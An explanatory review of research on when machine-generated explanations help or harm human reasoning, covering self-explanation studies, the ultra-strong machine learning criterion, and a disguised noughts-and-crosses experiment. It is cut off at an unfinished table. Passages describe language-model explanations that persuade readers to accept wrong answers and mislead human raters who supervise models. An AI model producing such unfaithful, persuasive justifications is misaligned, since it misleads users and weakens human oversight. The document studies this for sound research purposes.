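# How to judge whether machine-generated explanations harm human reasoning: the evidence from cognitive science

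## What an explanation can do to the person who reads it

A machine-generated explanation uses words, rules, pictures or highlighted inputs from a computer model to show a person why an answer or a move is right. People read such explanations to decide whether to accept a particular answer, or to learn to solve similar problems themselves. On average, explanations help people learn a little, but some leave people reasoning worse than they would have alone. An explanation counts as harmful, for a stated group of people and task, when those people do worse on new cases after studying examples with the explanation than after studying the same examples without it. Researchers have no agreed way to test for this, but they have several decades of experiments on how people learn from teachers' explanations, and a smaller, newer set on explanations by machines.

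An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately crude model to predict who will pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, slightly less than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone passes. The experimenters showed 83 participants eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw little else except a note on where the model came from. Another also saw accuracy figures. The last group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores on every measure in the data, and short profiles of three similar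 candidates with their real exam results.

Every item in the display was accurate but misleading. The charts made it look as if the model used grades and class rank, which it ignored. The real results of similar candidates hid that the model would have failed every Black man among them. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least to read, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the whole rule. Correll and colleagues designed the display to mislead, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary explanations do. It does show that checking each statement for accuracy is not enough to rule out a misleading explanation.

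### Kinds of explanation

Some models learn rules that a programmer can put directly into words. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, recounts a case from the mid-1990s, when researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A doctor who followed the rule and sent asthmatics home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. Here the readable rule helped by revealing the problem to the researchers. They decided against using neural networks on patients, although these were the most accurate models, and chose a simpler statistical method.

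Other explanations highlight the parts of a picture, text or graph that most influenced the model's answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested such highlights on 200 people, using artificial graphs that nobody could have known about beforehand. They made the highlights 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked participants to predict the AI's decisions. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The experiment found no conclusive difference between 85% and 100%, so a somewhat wrong explanation may do no measurable harm, at least on this task.

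Language models give reasons for their answers in fluent prose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, distinguish three forms these reasons take. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. A summary of that trace is what the leading companies show their users. A post-hoc explanation is written afterwards to justify an answer the model has already given. None of these has to describe the computation that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) separates faithful explanations, which reflect the factors that influenced the model's answer, from plausible ones, which merely convince the reader. A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and a plausible explanation can misstate why the model gave a correct answer. Because faithfulness is about how an explanation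 relates to the model, a test of faithfulness cannot replace a test of harm to the reader, or the reverse.

Papers on language models often call such an account the model's "self-explanation", but psychologists use the word for an explanation that people produce for themselves rather than receive from someone else.

### Receiving an explanation and producing one

Early studies of learning found that students who explain worked solutions to themselves tend to do well on later tests. Hausmann and VanLehn set out two possible reasons in *A comparison of self-explanation to instructional explanation*. The attention hypothesis is that students learn from the content of the explanation, so those who attend to a good explanation written by somebody else should gain just as much. The generation hypothesis is that students learn by producing the explanation themselves, so a ready-made one should help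 little more than none.

The older evidence is mixed. Brown and Kane told children a story about animal micry, giving some the general rule and asking others why a furry caterpillar would want to look like a snake. Of the children who answered correctly, 85% then solved a similar question about new stories, against 45% of those who had heard the rule. This tests transfer, the use of what was learned on one kind of problem to solve another. The comparison favors self-explanation because the 85% leaves out children who never found the answer, and Hausmann and VanLehn add that the children who heard the rule may not have paid much attention to it. Lovett found the opposite with probability problems. Students who read the experimenter's explanations of worked examples did better on distant transfer problems than students who explained the examples themselves. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student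 Learning*, report that in the other half of that experiment, where students solved the problems instead of studying solutions, those who received no explanation did better.

Hausmann and VanLehn's own study, with 104 physics students, independently varied whether worked examples justified every step or omitted the justifications, and whether students had to explain each step or paraphrase it, with half in each condition. Paraphrasing tends to suppress self-explanation. Students who explained made fewer errors and asked for less help on the practice problems. They kept some of this advantage in a later unit on magnetic fields, where having seen the justifications made no difference. Results on an exam a week later were mixed. On balance, the study favours having students generate explanations themselves, though it tested well-prepared students on one topic.

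A larger body of work also finds a benefit from self-explanation. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers, tabulates results from a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, which statistically pooled many studies. Learners prompted to self-explain outperformed those given no additional explanation by 0.67 standard deviations across 41 studies. They outperformed those given an instructor's explanation by 0.35 standard deviations, but only six studies made that comparison.

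### Why explanations usually help

In *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, Edwards, Williams and colleagues define explaining as answering a why-question to understand something, and they review several ways it improves learning. One way is by directing people to general patterns. In experiments by Williams and Lombrozo, adults learned to sort eight robots into two types. Body shape sorted six of them correctly, while a less obvious feature, whether the feet were pointed or flat underneath, sorted all eight. Participants who explained why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to discover the foot rule and less likely to report the body-shape rule. However, this preference for broad rules can also lead people to overgeneralise where exceptions matter.

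Explaining also connects new material to what people already know. When the experimenters labelled robots "indoor" and "outdoor" instead of using nonsense names, people who explained paid more attention to the feet, which plausibly matter for walking outside, than to the antennae. The labels made no difference to people who only studied the robots. People who try to explain something and cannot finish also discover what they do not know.

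*Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning* (Brockbank and Walker, 2022) examined which part of learning benefits from explaining. Participants saw which fishing lures had caught fish and either explained or described each result. Those who explained were more likely to come up with the broad rule that lures with a pointed lower part catch fish. When shown a list of candidate rules, however, the two groups did not differ in how they rated them. If explaining mainly improves the search for ideas, readers given a ready-made explanation may skip the step that would have helped them most. This is an inference, since the experiment did not test ready-made explanations.

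Explanations from a knowledgeable source are usually correct, and they help learners past difficulties they could not resolve alone. Students left to explain things to themselves sometimes produce a wrong explanation and then believe they understand.

Wittwer and Renkl pooled 21 experiments that compared worked examples with and without an instructor's explanations. Lee and Anderson report that the explanations improved learning by 0.16 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The gain was larger for understanding why a method works (0.36) than for skill in carrying it out. It was clearly positive in mathematics (0.22) but unclear in other subjects, including science. The gain was smaller when the comparison group had support for self-explanation, and prompting learners to explain the examples to themselves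 worked as well as adding the instructor's explanation.

These explanations were written by teachers, who know the subject and intend to teach it. Their average effect is so close to zero that some individual explanations could do harm, and some experiments in this literature found that they did. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a machine-generated explanation will help its reader, but that guess deserves little confidence.

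### Four kinds of harm

An explanation can harm people's reasoning in at least four ways. People may make worse decisions while they have the explanation, perform worse afterwards without it, become overconfident, or stop looking for alternatives. These categories are based on what experimenters have measured and are not an established standard, but they are useful because one kind of harm often occurs without the others.

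AI research has focused most on the decisions people make while they can see the explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. This danger is usually called overreliance, which means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone.

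Palod and colleagues looked for the same pattern with language models. They gave high school graduates hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, together with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw a post-hoc explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their figures support a weaker claim. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%, and with 25 people in each group, the five-point rise in accepted errors could easily be chance. Still, the example shows how an explanation can increase both correct judgements and accepted mistakes, so whether it is worth having depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

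People who had studied a machine-learned strategy for a simple board game did worse once the explanation was no longer available. Research on teaching suggests two mechanisms. When Schworm and Renkl taught student teachers to design worked examples, instructional explanations hurt learning among participants who were also explaining things to themselves, but helped those who were not. Participants also explained less to themselves when they had an explanation to read.

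The other mechanism is overload. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one moment, and an explanation takes up part of it. Ward and Sweller gave tenth-grade students worked examples in optics and, for one group, added explanatory text that was not integrated with the rest of the example. Students in that group had to hold one source in mind while they searched the other. They learned no more than students who only practised on problems, and less than students given the examples without the added text. The placement of the text may have mattered more than its content, so the experiment provides evidence against badly arranged explanations but little evidence about well-arranged ones.

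Explanations can create false confidence even when performance stays the same. Gerjets and colleagues varied how much explanation accompanied probability examples. Students who received more explanation studied longer and felt more successful, but their test results were no different. Highlighted inputs can have a similar effect. In a study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' self-ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so self-assessment failed when readers most needed a warning. Psychologists had long known that people overestimate how well they understand the way things work, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth.

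The evidence for narrowed search comes from young children. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a mirror. An adult showed some of the children the squeak and announced, "This is how my toy works!" Others saw the adult set off the squeak as if by accident, saw the demonstration break off when the adult had to leave, or saw no demonstration. The children were then left to play. Although the lesson was true, those who received it found fewer of the other three functions, an average of 0.72, compared with 1.15 for those who saw no demonstration and 1.2 and 1.3 for the other two groups.

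Bonawitz and colleagues regard the children's inference as rational. In their model, a learner who sees evidence d updates the belief in each hypothesis h on the assumption that a helpful teacher chose d to make the right hypothesis more credible:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P_learner(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

Suppose, for illustration, that a child thinks a toy is equally likely to do one thing or several. If the toy squeaks by accident, the child's belief stays at 50%, because the squeak is about as probable either way. But if a knowledgeable teacher shows only the squeak, and such a teacher would leave out further functions only one time in ten, the child's belief that there is nothing more to find should rise to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. The demonstration shrinks the hypothesis space, which is the set of rules the learner has to choose among. This saves effort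 if the teacher has shown everything that matters, but misleads the learner if not.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated the core of the experiment with 148 preschoolers and a different toy. Children who received a demonstration with instruction again tried fewer actions and found fewer functions than children who played freely, although the planned comparison with the other experimental groups was not significant for functions found. In another group, each child discovered a first function alone, and the adult then confirmed, in the same words, that this was how one could play with the toy. These children explored about as widely as those who played freely. The reduced exploration therefore seems to come from the combination of showing and telling. Experiments with toys cannot establish whether adults who read a model's output make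 the same assumption about it that a child makes about a teacher.

### Why this matters for supervising AI

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of AI models understandable to people, and the value of its explanations depends on what readers do with them. The stakes are higher when the readers supervise models. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, so if an explanation persuades a rater that a wrong answer is right, the model can learn the error. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), addresses such "systematic human error", which it attributes to raters' limited attention, biases and flawed reasoning. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, some of them institute staff, point out in their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, that familiar biases already distort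 these ratings and that people can no longer reliably check the work of systems more capable than themselves. One remedy is to give raters AI assistants, so AISI asks whether people rely on them too little or too much, given how accurate the assistants are.

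## Choosing the comparison that shows harm

Harm from an explanation, like overreliance on an AI assistant, depends on how well people would have done without it. When people get 60% of new cases right after reading an explanation, it has helped them if they would otherwise have got 50% right and harmed them if they would have got 70% right. An assessor has to choose the comparison before running the test, because the same explanation can look helpful against one baseline and harmful against another.

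### Michie's criteria and the explanatory effect

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie built a comparison of this kind into a definition of machine learning. A system meets his weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied only the data. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts most of modern machine learning at the weak level, including AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players.

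Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the ultra-strong criterion into a subtraction:

E_ex = C_ex − C

C is a group's average accuracy on new cases after a short look at a set of examples. C_ex is the average accuracy after a short look at an explanation of what a learning algorithm found in those examples. The explanatory effect, E_ex, is C_ex minus C, and it applies only to the rule, people, algorithm and examples tested. The explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative, as with the board-game strategy. If the effect is zero, the explanation made no observable difference, so a system can fail the ultra-strong criterion without being harmful.

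The people whose results make up C also get help. In the board-game study, both groups saw which of two moves was right during training, but only one group also saw an explanation. C therefore measures what people learn from examples with answers, which is often a lot.

Taken literally, these verdicts almost never allow for "no effect", because two groups of people hardly ever have exactly the same average. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tightened the procedure in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They require two separate groups, drawn at random and large enough, and they test both on new cases with the study material out of sight. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, the difference must be positive and pass a statistical test. They state this requirement only for benefit. It seems reasonable to require a negative difference to pass a statistical test too before calling an explanation harmful,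 but that is an inference and not part of their definition.

In their own experiment, they taught 144 people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. Forty people learned from examples alone, 62 also received explanations generated with language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Across all participants, the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on either of two related tasks, so the experiment demonstrated neither benefit nor harm.

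The group with expert explanations is useful because, if an expert's explanation helps and the machine's does not, the problem lies in the machine's explanation and not in the difficulty of the task. A weakness of the design is that only the two groups with explanations saw highlights in the feedback on their practice answers. Any difference between them and the examples-only group would have reflected the combined effect of the text and the highlights.

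### The first system to meet the criterion

For thirty years nobody reported a test of the ultra-strong criterion on people. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, described the first system to pass one in 2018. The researchers modelled their measure on school comprehension tests, in which pupils read a text and answer questions about it, but they used a set of rules as the text.

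The experimenters took a familiar relation, grandparent, and disguised it as invented chemistry. Participants read a list of observations, each stating that one substance turns into another through a reaction called q1 or q2. They also read a short list of test results showing whether certain pairs of substances were "exothermic", meaning that getting from one to the other releases energy. The hidden rule was that a pair is exothermic if a chain of exactly two reactions, of either kind, leads from the first substance to the second. For example, ac turns into ag through q2, and ag turns into an through q1, so the pair ac and an is exothermic. The pair aj and ap is not, because a single reaction connects them. If q1 and q2 are replaced with "father" and "mother", the rule describes grandparents.

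Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, found the answer and expressed it as four rules, one for each possible sequence of two reactions. The experimenters then tested 43 cognitive science undergraduates, all with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the rules' programming language. A random 22 first tried to find the rule themselves and answered seven questions about new pairs, then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task before they saw the rules and answered the questions, to keep time and effort similar between the groups.

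Of the 22 students who searched for the rule, 13 wrote something down and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before seeing the rules and 5.24 afterwards. The students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relational rules are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once someone states them.

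The size of the benefit depends on which scores one compares. The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is about 50 percentage points, but it compares people with their earlier selves, who had less practice with the questions. The comparison closest to the formula is between the two randomly assigned groups, one before it had the rules (1.76) and the other after (4.33), a difference of about 37 points. Leaving out the successful student makes little difference, since including that student's perfect score would raise the 1.76 average only to 2.0.

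Two other features of the study make it weaker evidence of learning. A student who guessed at every question would have averaged about three correct answers, because five questions had two possible answers and two had four. The students without the rules scored well below that, presumably because they often chose the "don't know" option. Part of the gain may have come from students being more willing to answer. Also, a companion experiment on family relations showed students the rules again alongside the questions. If the chemistry test did the same, it showed that students could follow a rule in front of them, but not that they would remember it.

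A task this hard is well suited to showing benefit but not harm, because when people without an explanation already score near the bottom, even a terrible explanation can hardly lower their scores. A test for harm needs a task on which unaided people do reasonably well. This requirement is an inference from the numbers above, and no published standard contains it.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes holding "AI scientists" to the ultra-strong criterion. These are systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, and revise their beliefs based on the results. For discoveries that no human scientist could make from the same data, the baseline would be close to zero. Nearly any explanation that conveyed something true would then pass, even if it left scientists with a badly distorted picture of the rest of the theory. The test would be more demanding if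 it also included questions that scientists can already answer, because their scores could then fall.

### Four conditions

When a machine advises people on particular cases, it may give them an answer, an explanation, or both. Separating the effects of the answer and the explanation takes four randomly assigned groups. One works unaided, one sees only the answer, one sees only the explanation, and one sees both. None of the sources discussed prescribes this design, but it follows from the need to change one thing at a time.

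The scores below are invented. Each is the percentage of new cases that a group judges correctly, for two imaginary machines.

| What people receive | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaided) | 60 | 70 |
| Answer only | 75 | 58 |
| Answer and explanation | 68 | 64 |
| Explanation only | 63 | 66 |

With machine A, people who see only the answer score 15 points higher than unaided people, while people who see both the answer and the explanation score 8 points higher. Adding the explanation therefore lowers scores by 7 points. This could happen if the machine is usually right but the explanation sounds weak, leading people to reject good answers. Someone who compared only the people given the explanation with unaided people would miss this harm and conclude that the explanation helps.

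Machine B is the reverse case. Its answers are often wrong, and seeing them lowers people's accuracy from 70% to 58%. Adding the explanation exposes some of the mistakes and raises accuracy to 64%. That is 6 points higher than with the answer alone, but people still do worse than they would without the machine.

A comparison with unaided people therefore measures the combined effect of the answer and the explanation. It is the right comparison for deciding whether to introduce a system, but it counts the answer's benefits as the explanation's. A comparison with people who see only the answer isolates what the explanation adds, which a designer needs to know when the system is already in use. However, it misses any harm from the answers themselves. Used alone, each comparison gives a misleading recommendation for one of the two machines in the examples above.

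The explanation-only group shows whether the explanation is useful on its own. With machine A, people gain 3 points from the explanation alone, so the loss must come from the way they combine it with the answer. A designer might fix this by showing the explanation first and the answer later. This condition can be hard to use in practice because many explanations give the answer away, and removing every hint of it can leave an explanation that nobody would use.

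The same four conditions apply to teaching experiments, but the experimenter varies what people see while they study and then tests everyone without the machine. The explanatory effect is the difference between the "answer and explanation" group and the "answer only" group. Advice experiments measure how well people answer with the machine's help, so a good result in one kind of experiment does not imply a good result in the other.

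### When the machine would do better alone

A fifth possible comparison is with the machine alone. Suppose machine A judges 80% of the cases correctly, and people who see its answer and explanation judge 68% correctly. They do better than unaided people but worse than the machine.

Real systems often show this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The help raised people's accuracy by 14 points but left it 4 points below the AI's. In another experiment with the same design, people identified birds in pictures with help from an AI that was also 73% accurate. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's help were right 90% of the time, more often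 than either people or the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations to combine results measured on different scales. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. It fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

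About half of the results came from systems that gave explanations. These results did not differ significantly from the rest against either baseline, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention to other factors. That is sensible advice for someone looking for large average gains, but the finding is weaker evidence about harm. Explanations were not randomly assigned to experiments, so the experiments with them differed from those without in many other ways. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so an average difference near zero could hide both helpful and harmful explanations.

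Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. But gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), which the 2024 analysis did not find. The difference could reflect the newer technology, since the 2024 analysis covered mostly non-generative systems, or other features of the experiments that included explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they do not claim that explanations caused the gains.

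Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the people added anything. Still, the AI's own score is the wrong baseline in some situations. Law or safety may require a person to decide, and catching a few disastrous errors may justify a small loss in average accuracy. The AI's score is also irrelevant in teaching, where the aim is for people to manage without the AI. Neither analysis shows what happens to people's own skills, because the pooled results describe performance with the AI's help and not what people retain.

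### What an ideal decision-maker could gain

Comparing groups shows an explanation's effect, but not how large that effect could have been. A two-point gain is large if the maximum possible was three points, but small if it was twenty. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose using decision theory to work out the maximum first.

The assessor first lists the possible states of the world, the actions a person can take, and the payoff for each combination, then uses past cases to estimate the probability of each state given the evidence. An ideal decision-maker knows all these probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient who does not, and 0.5 for no biopsy. An ideal doctor who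 knows nothing about the individual patient can expect a payoff of about 0.5. An ideal doctor who has the patient's data, including chest X-rays, can expect about 0.12 more.

Guo and colleagues call this difference the theoretic value of explanation, although the calculation involves no explanation at all. Their reason is a theorem. A program produces the explanation z from the case x and the model's prediction ŷ, so z contains nothing that x and ŷ do not already contain. For any state s:

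P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

Reading the explanation changes neither the ideal decision-maker's beliefs nor the best action. An explanation can help only someone who doesn't use all the information in the case on their own, and at most it can make up for what they missed.

The theorem assumes a reader who already knows how evidence relates to outcomes. The chemistry students did not know this, so a rule could teach them something. The approach is therefore better suited to advice on individual cases than to teaching.

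Guo and colleagues add two quantities that involve people. The human-complementary value measures how much of the available gain people leave unused when they decide without the explanation. To calculate it, the assessor collects those decisions, works out the payoff an ideal decision-maker could achieve from them alone, and subtracts it from the payoff available with the full case. The behavioural value is the average payoff of people who receive the case, the prediction and the explanation (the "answer and explanation" condition) minus that of people who receive only the case and the prediction ("answer only").

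Of these three quantities, only the behavioural value can reveal harm. An ideal decision-maker can ignore useless information, so extra information never lowers the ideal score. A high theoretic value means that an explanation could help, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation will mislead the people who read it. The calculation also needs cases with known outcomes, and for text or images the assessor has to group similar cases together first, so the maximum is an estimate.

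Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies to show what the method adds. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, which left plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8.

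The other study was the one by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations. Participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative, and the comparison group saw the model's confidence. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already reflected. For books, all four types of explanation raised accuracy by between zero and one point. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment, although they made the calculation afterwards.

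When people sorting beer reviews saw arguments for both possible labels, their accuracy fell by 2 points, with an interval from 1 to 3. Judged by the sign of the difference, these explanations were harmful. But this was one of eight comparisons, so chance could plausibly have produced the result, and a 2-point loss may not matter much for this task.

The hotel study also showed some participants highlights on words chosen at random, a condition more studies should include. Their accuracy rose by 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10 that overlaps with the result for the real highlights. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with which words the model used. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully, or made the machine look more credible so that they accepted more of its answers. Accepting more answers would raise accuracy on tasks where the machine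 outperforms people and lower it on tasks where the machine does worse.

Researchers can help distinguish these possibilities by giving one group a sham explanation that matches the real one in length and format. If people reason better with the real explanation than with the sham, its content is useful. If they reason worse, its content is harmful, even when both groups outperform people who saw no explanation.

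## A learned game strategy whose explanation lowered play

Ai and colleagues introduced the concept of an explanatory effect in a 2021 study of a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Explanations of a computer program's winning strategy improved people's play in one kind of position and seem to have worsened it in another, although the strategy was correct in both. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had looked for this kind of harm. Their result rests on a small number of participants and a p-value whose meaning is unclear from the paper.

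### Noughts and crosses in disguise

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a line wins. Many adults already play it perfectly, so an explanation could not improve their play. The researchers therefore invented the Island Game, which has the same structure but looks quite different.

The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources, such as water or fish. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories represent the nine squares of a noughts-and-crosses grid, and the islands and resources represent its eight winning lines. If the islands are the three rows, for example, five kinds of resource represent the three columns and two diagonals. The territory matching the centre square has three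 resources, because one column and both diagonals pass through it. Every position in one game has a counterpart in the other, so corresponding moves win in both.

Psychologists call two such problems isomorphic. People who notice that a new problem matches one they know can usually apply the same solution, but they often miss the match when the two look different. The researchers relied on players missing it. The disguise also removes a visual aid, which may matter for the results. A player can see at a glance that two marks on a grid line up with an empty square, but has to compare labels to work this out on the islands.

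### The rules the program learned

The strategy came from MIPlain, a relative of the Metagol program that had learned the chemistry rule. MIPlain plays as the first player and treats moves that lead to a win as examples of good play. It stores the games it draws or loses, and later retraces them with its improved strategy to find moves that do not win. It expresses its strategy as logical rules and chooses between possible sets of rules by how efficiently they run.

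MIPlain's designers built in the ability to generate legal moves, recognise a win and count pairs. A pair is two marks by the same player on a line whose third square is empty, which means the player is threatening to win on the next move. In the Island Game, a player who holds two territories of an island has a pair if the third is still free, and the same goes for resources. The researchers also taught the concept of a pair to everyone in the experiment, including the people who received no explanations.

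MIPlain learned one rule for each distance from victory:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Your opponent then blocks it, which leaves you with no pair, and from that position you must be able to win in two moves by the previous rule.

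The two-move rule works because the opponent can block only one pair per turn and, having no pair, cannot win first. An earlier program called MIGO learned to win without counting pairs. Its rule for the same situation is to find a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor stop you from winning on your next turn. A player following MIGO's rule has to imagine every possible reply, while MIPlain's rule only requires counting the pairs a move would leave on the board.

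The three-move rule is much harder to use. It has four conditions about pairs. The player must have one pair, then none, then two, and when the player has two, the opponent must have none. Three of these conditions concern positions that arise only after the opponent has replied.

### One position and its explanation

During training, participants played Blue and chose between two highlighted territories. Everyone then learned which move was right. People in the explanation group also saw pictures with short comments, showing how the game would continue after each move.

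In one example, the right move gives Blue a pair on Island 3. The next picture shows the opponent taking the island's last territory to stop Blue from completing it. In the picture after that, Blue has two pairs, one in water and one in fish, and the opponent has none. The opponent can block the water or the fish but not both, so Blue wins. For the wrong move, the comment at each of Blue's turns is only "Not enough pair(s)". The comments explain the opponent's block, but readers had to work out why two pairs win. The researchers translated the program's rules into English and adjusted some of the wording by hand.

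The same sequence is easier to follow on an ordinary grid. Suppose X has the top left corner, O has the bottom right corner, and it is X's turn. X takes the top right corner, making a pair along the top row, and O has to fill the gap. X then takes the bottom left corner and has two pairs, one down the left side and one on the diagonal through the centre. O has no pair because its two marks share no line, so X wins on X's next turn.

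Suppose X starts with the top middle square instead. This move also gives X exactly one pair, so it meets the first condition of the three-move rule. But when O blocks at the top right corner, O gets a pair down the right side. X has to block that pair, and O then takes the bottom left corner, which gives O two pairs. X loses a game it could have won. Someone who remembered only the beginning of the rule could easily make this mistake.

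### The experiment and its results

Participants first learned the rules and played a practice game against a computer that moved at random. They then took a test of 15 positions, with one chance in each to pick the best move. Blue could win five of the positions in one move, five in two and five in three. Participants next trained on nine positions of the same three types. If the researchers divided these evenly, each person in the explanation group saw the longest rule applied only three times. In the final test, participants answered 15 questions without explanations, using the positions from the first test, rotated and flipped. The researchers limited each test to 15 questions to keep the session within an hour.

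The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks. For the main analysis, they used the 58 people whose scores before training were within one standard deviation of the average, with 29 in each group.

The groups started at a similar level on both two-move and three-move wins. After training, the explanation group did better than the other group on two-move wins (p = 0.028), but its performance on three-move wins fell (p = 0.005). The researchers found no benefit for one-move wins. Average scores appear only in a chart, so it is hard to say how large either change was.

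Because the same people had explanations in the same format throughout, whether the explanations helped seems to have depended on the kind of position. Averaging all 15 questions would have combined a gain with a loss and might have shown no effect. It is therefore sensible to require any test of harm to report each kind of case separately, though this requirement is inferred from the study and not proposed in it.

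### What the p-value for three-move wins compares

Ai and colleagues define harm as a difference between two groups. The p-value for two-move wins tests for this difference after training. The p-value for three-move wins may instead compare the explanation group with its own earlier score. In the published sentence that reports it, the researchers write that the groups had the same initial performance and that the explanation group's performance "reduced after receiving explanations", which, read literally, describes a change within that group. The paper gives no other p-value for three-move wins. An earlier draft has the same wording, so a late edit did not introduce the ambiguity.

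The p-value of 0.005 may come from a loosely described comparison between the groups, but the published text does not establish this. Ai and colleagues said they planned to compare the groups. In the abstract, they report that people whose explanations were too demanding did significantly worse than people who learned unaided, and in slides for a talk about the study, they label the three-move result "Harmful". In the paper's discussion section, however, they mention a difference between the groups only for two-move wins.

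An invented example shows why the comparison group matters. Suppose both groups start with an average of 3 right answers out of 5, and the explanation group falls to 2.2. If the comparison group improves to 3.2 with practice, the explanatory effect is −1, and the explanations did serious harm. If it falls to 2.3 because everyone is tiring, the effect is −0.1, and the explanations did almost nothing. The explanation group's decline and its p-value are the same in both cases.

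The researchers put the experiment's records online, so anyone could calculate the missing comparison. Without it, the study is good evidence that people got worse at three-move wins after studying the explanations, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused the decline.

### What participants could put into words

A different set of 30 online participants, 15 from each condition, also described their strategies in writing, as did 13 students at the University of Bamberg. After the final test, each person saw six of their own answers again and explained the thinking behind them. The researchers chose wrong or slow answers first.

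The researchers scored each description from 0 to 4. "This move gives me a pair" earned 1 point because it correctly mentions one element of the rule. A description earned 3 points if it was unambiguous and covered every element in the right order. To earn 4, it had to explain why the move works, for example by pointing out that the opponent can block only one of two pairs. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high quality. The table shows how many descriptions reached that level.

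| Position | Online, no explanation | Online, explanation | Students, no explanation | Students, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
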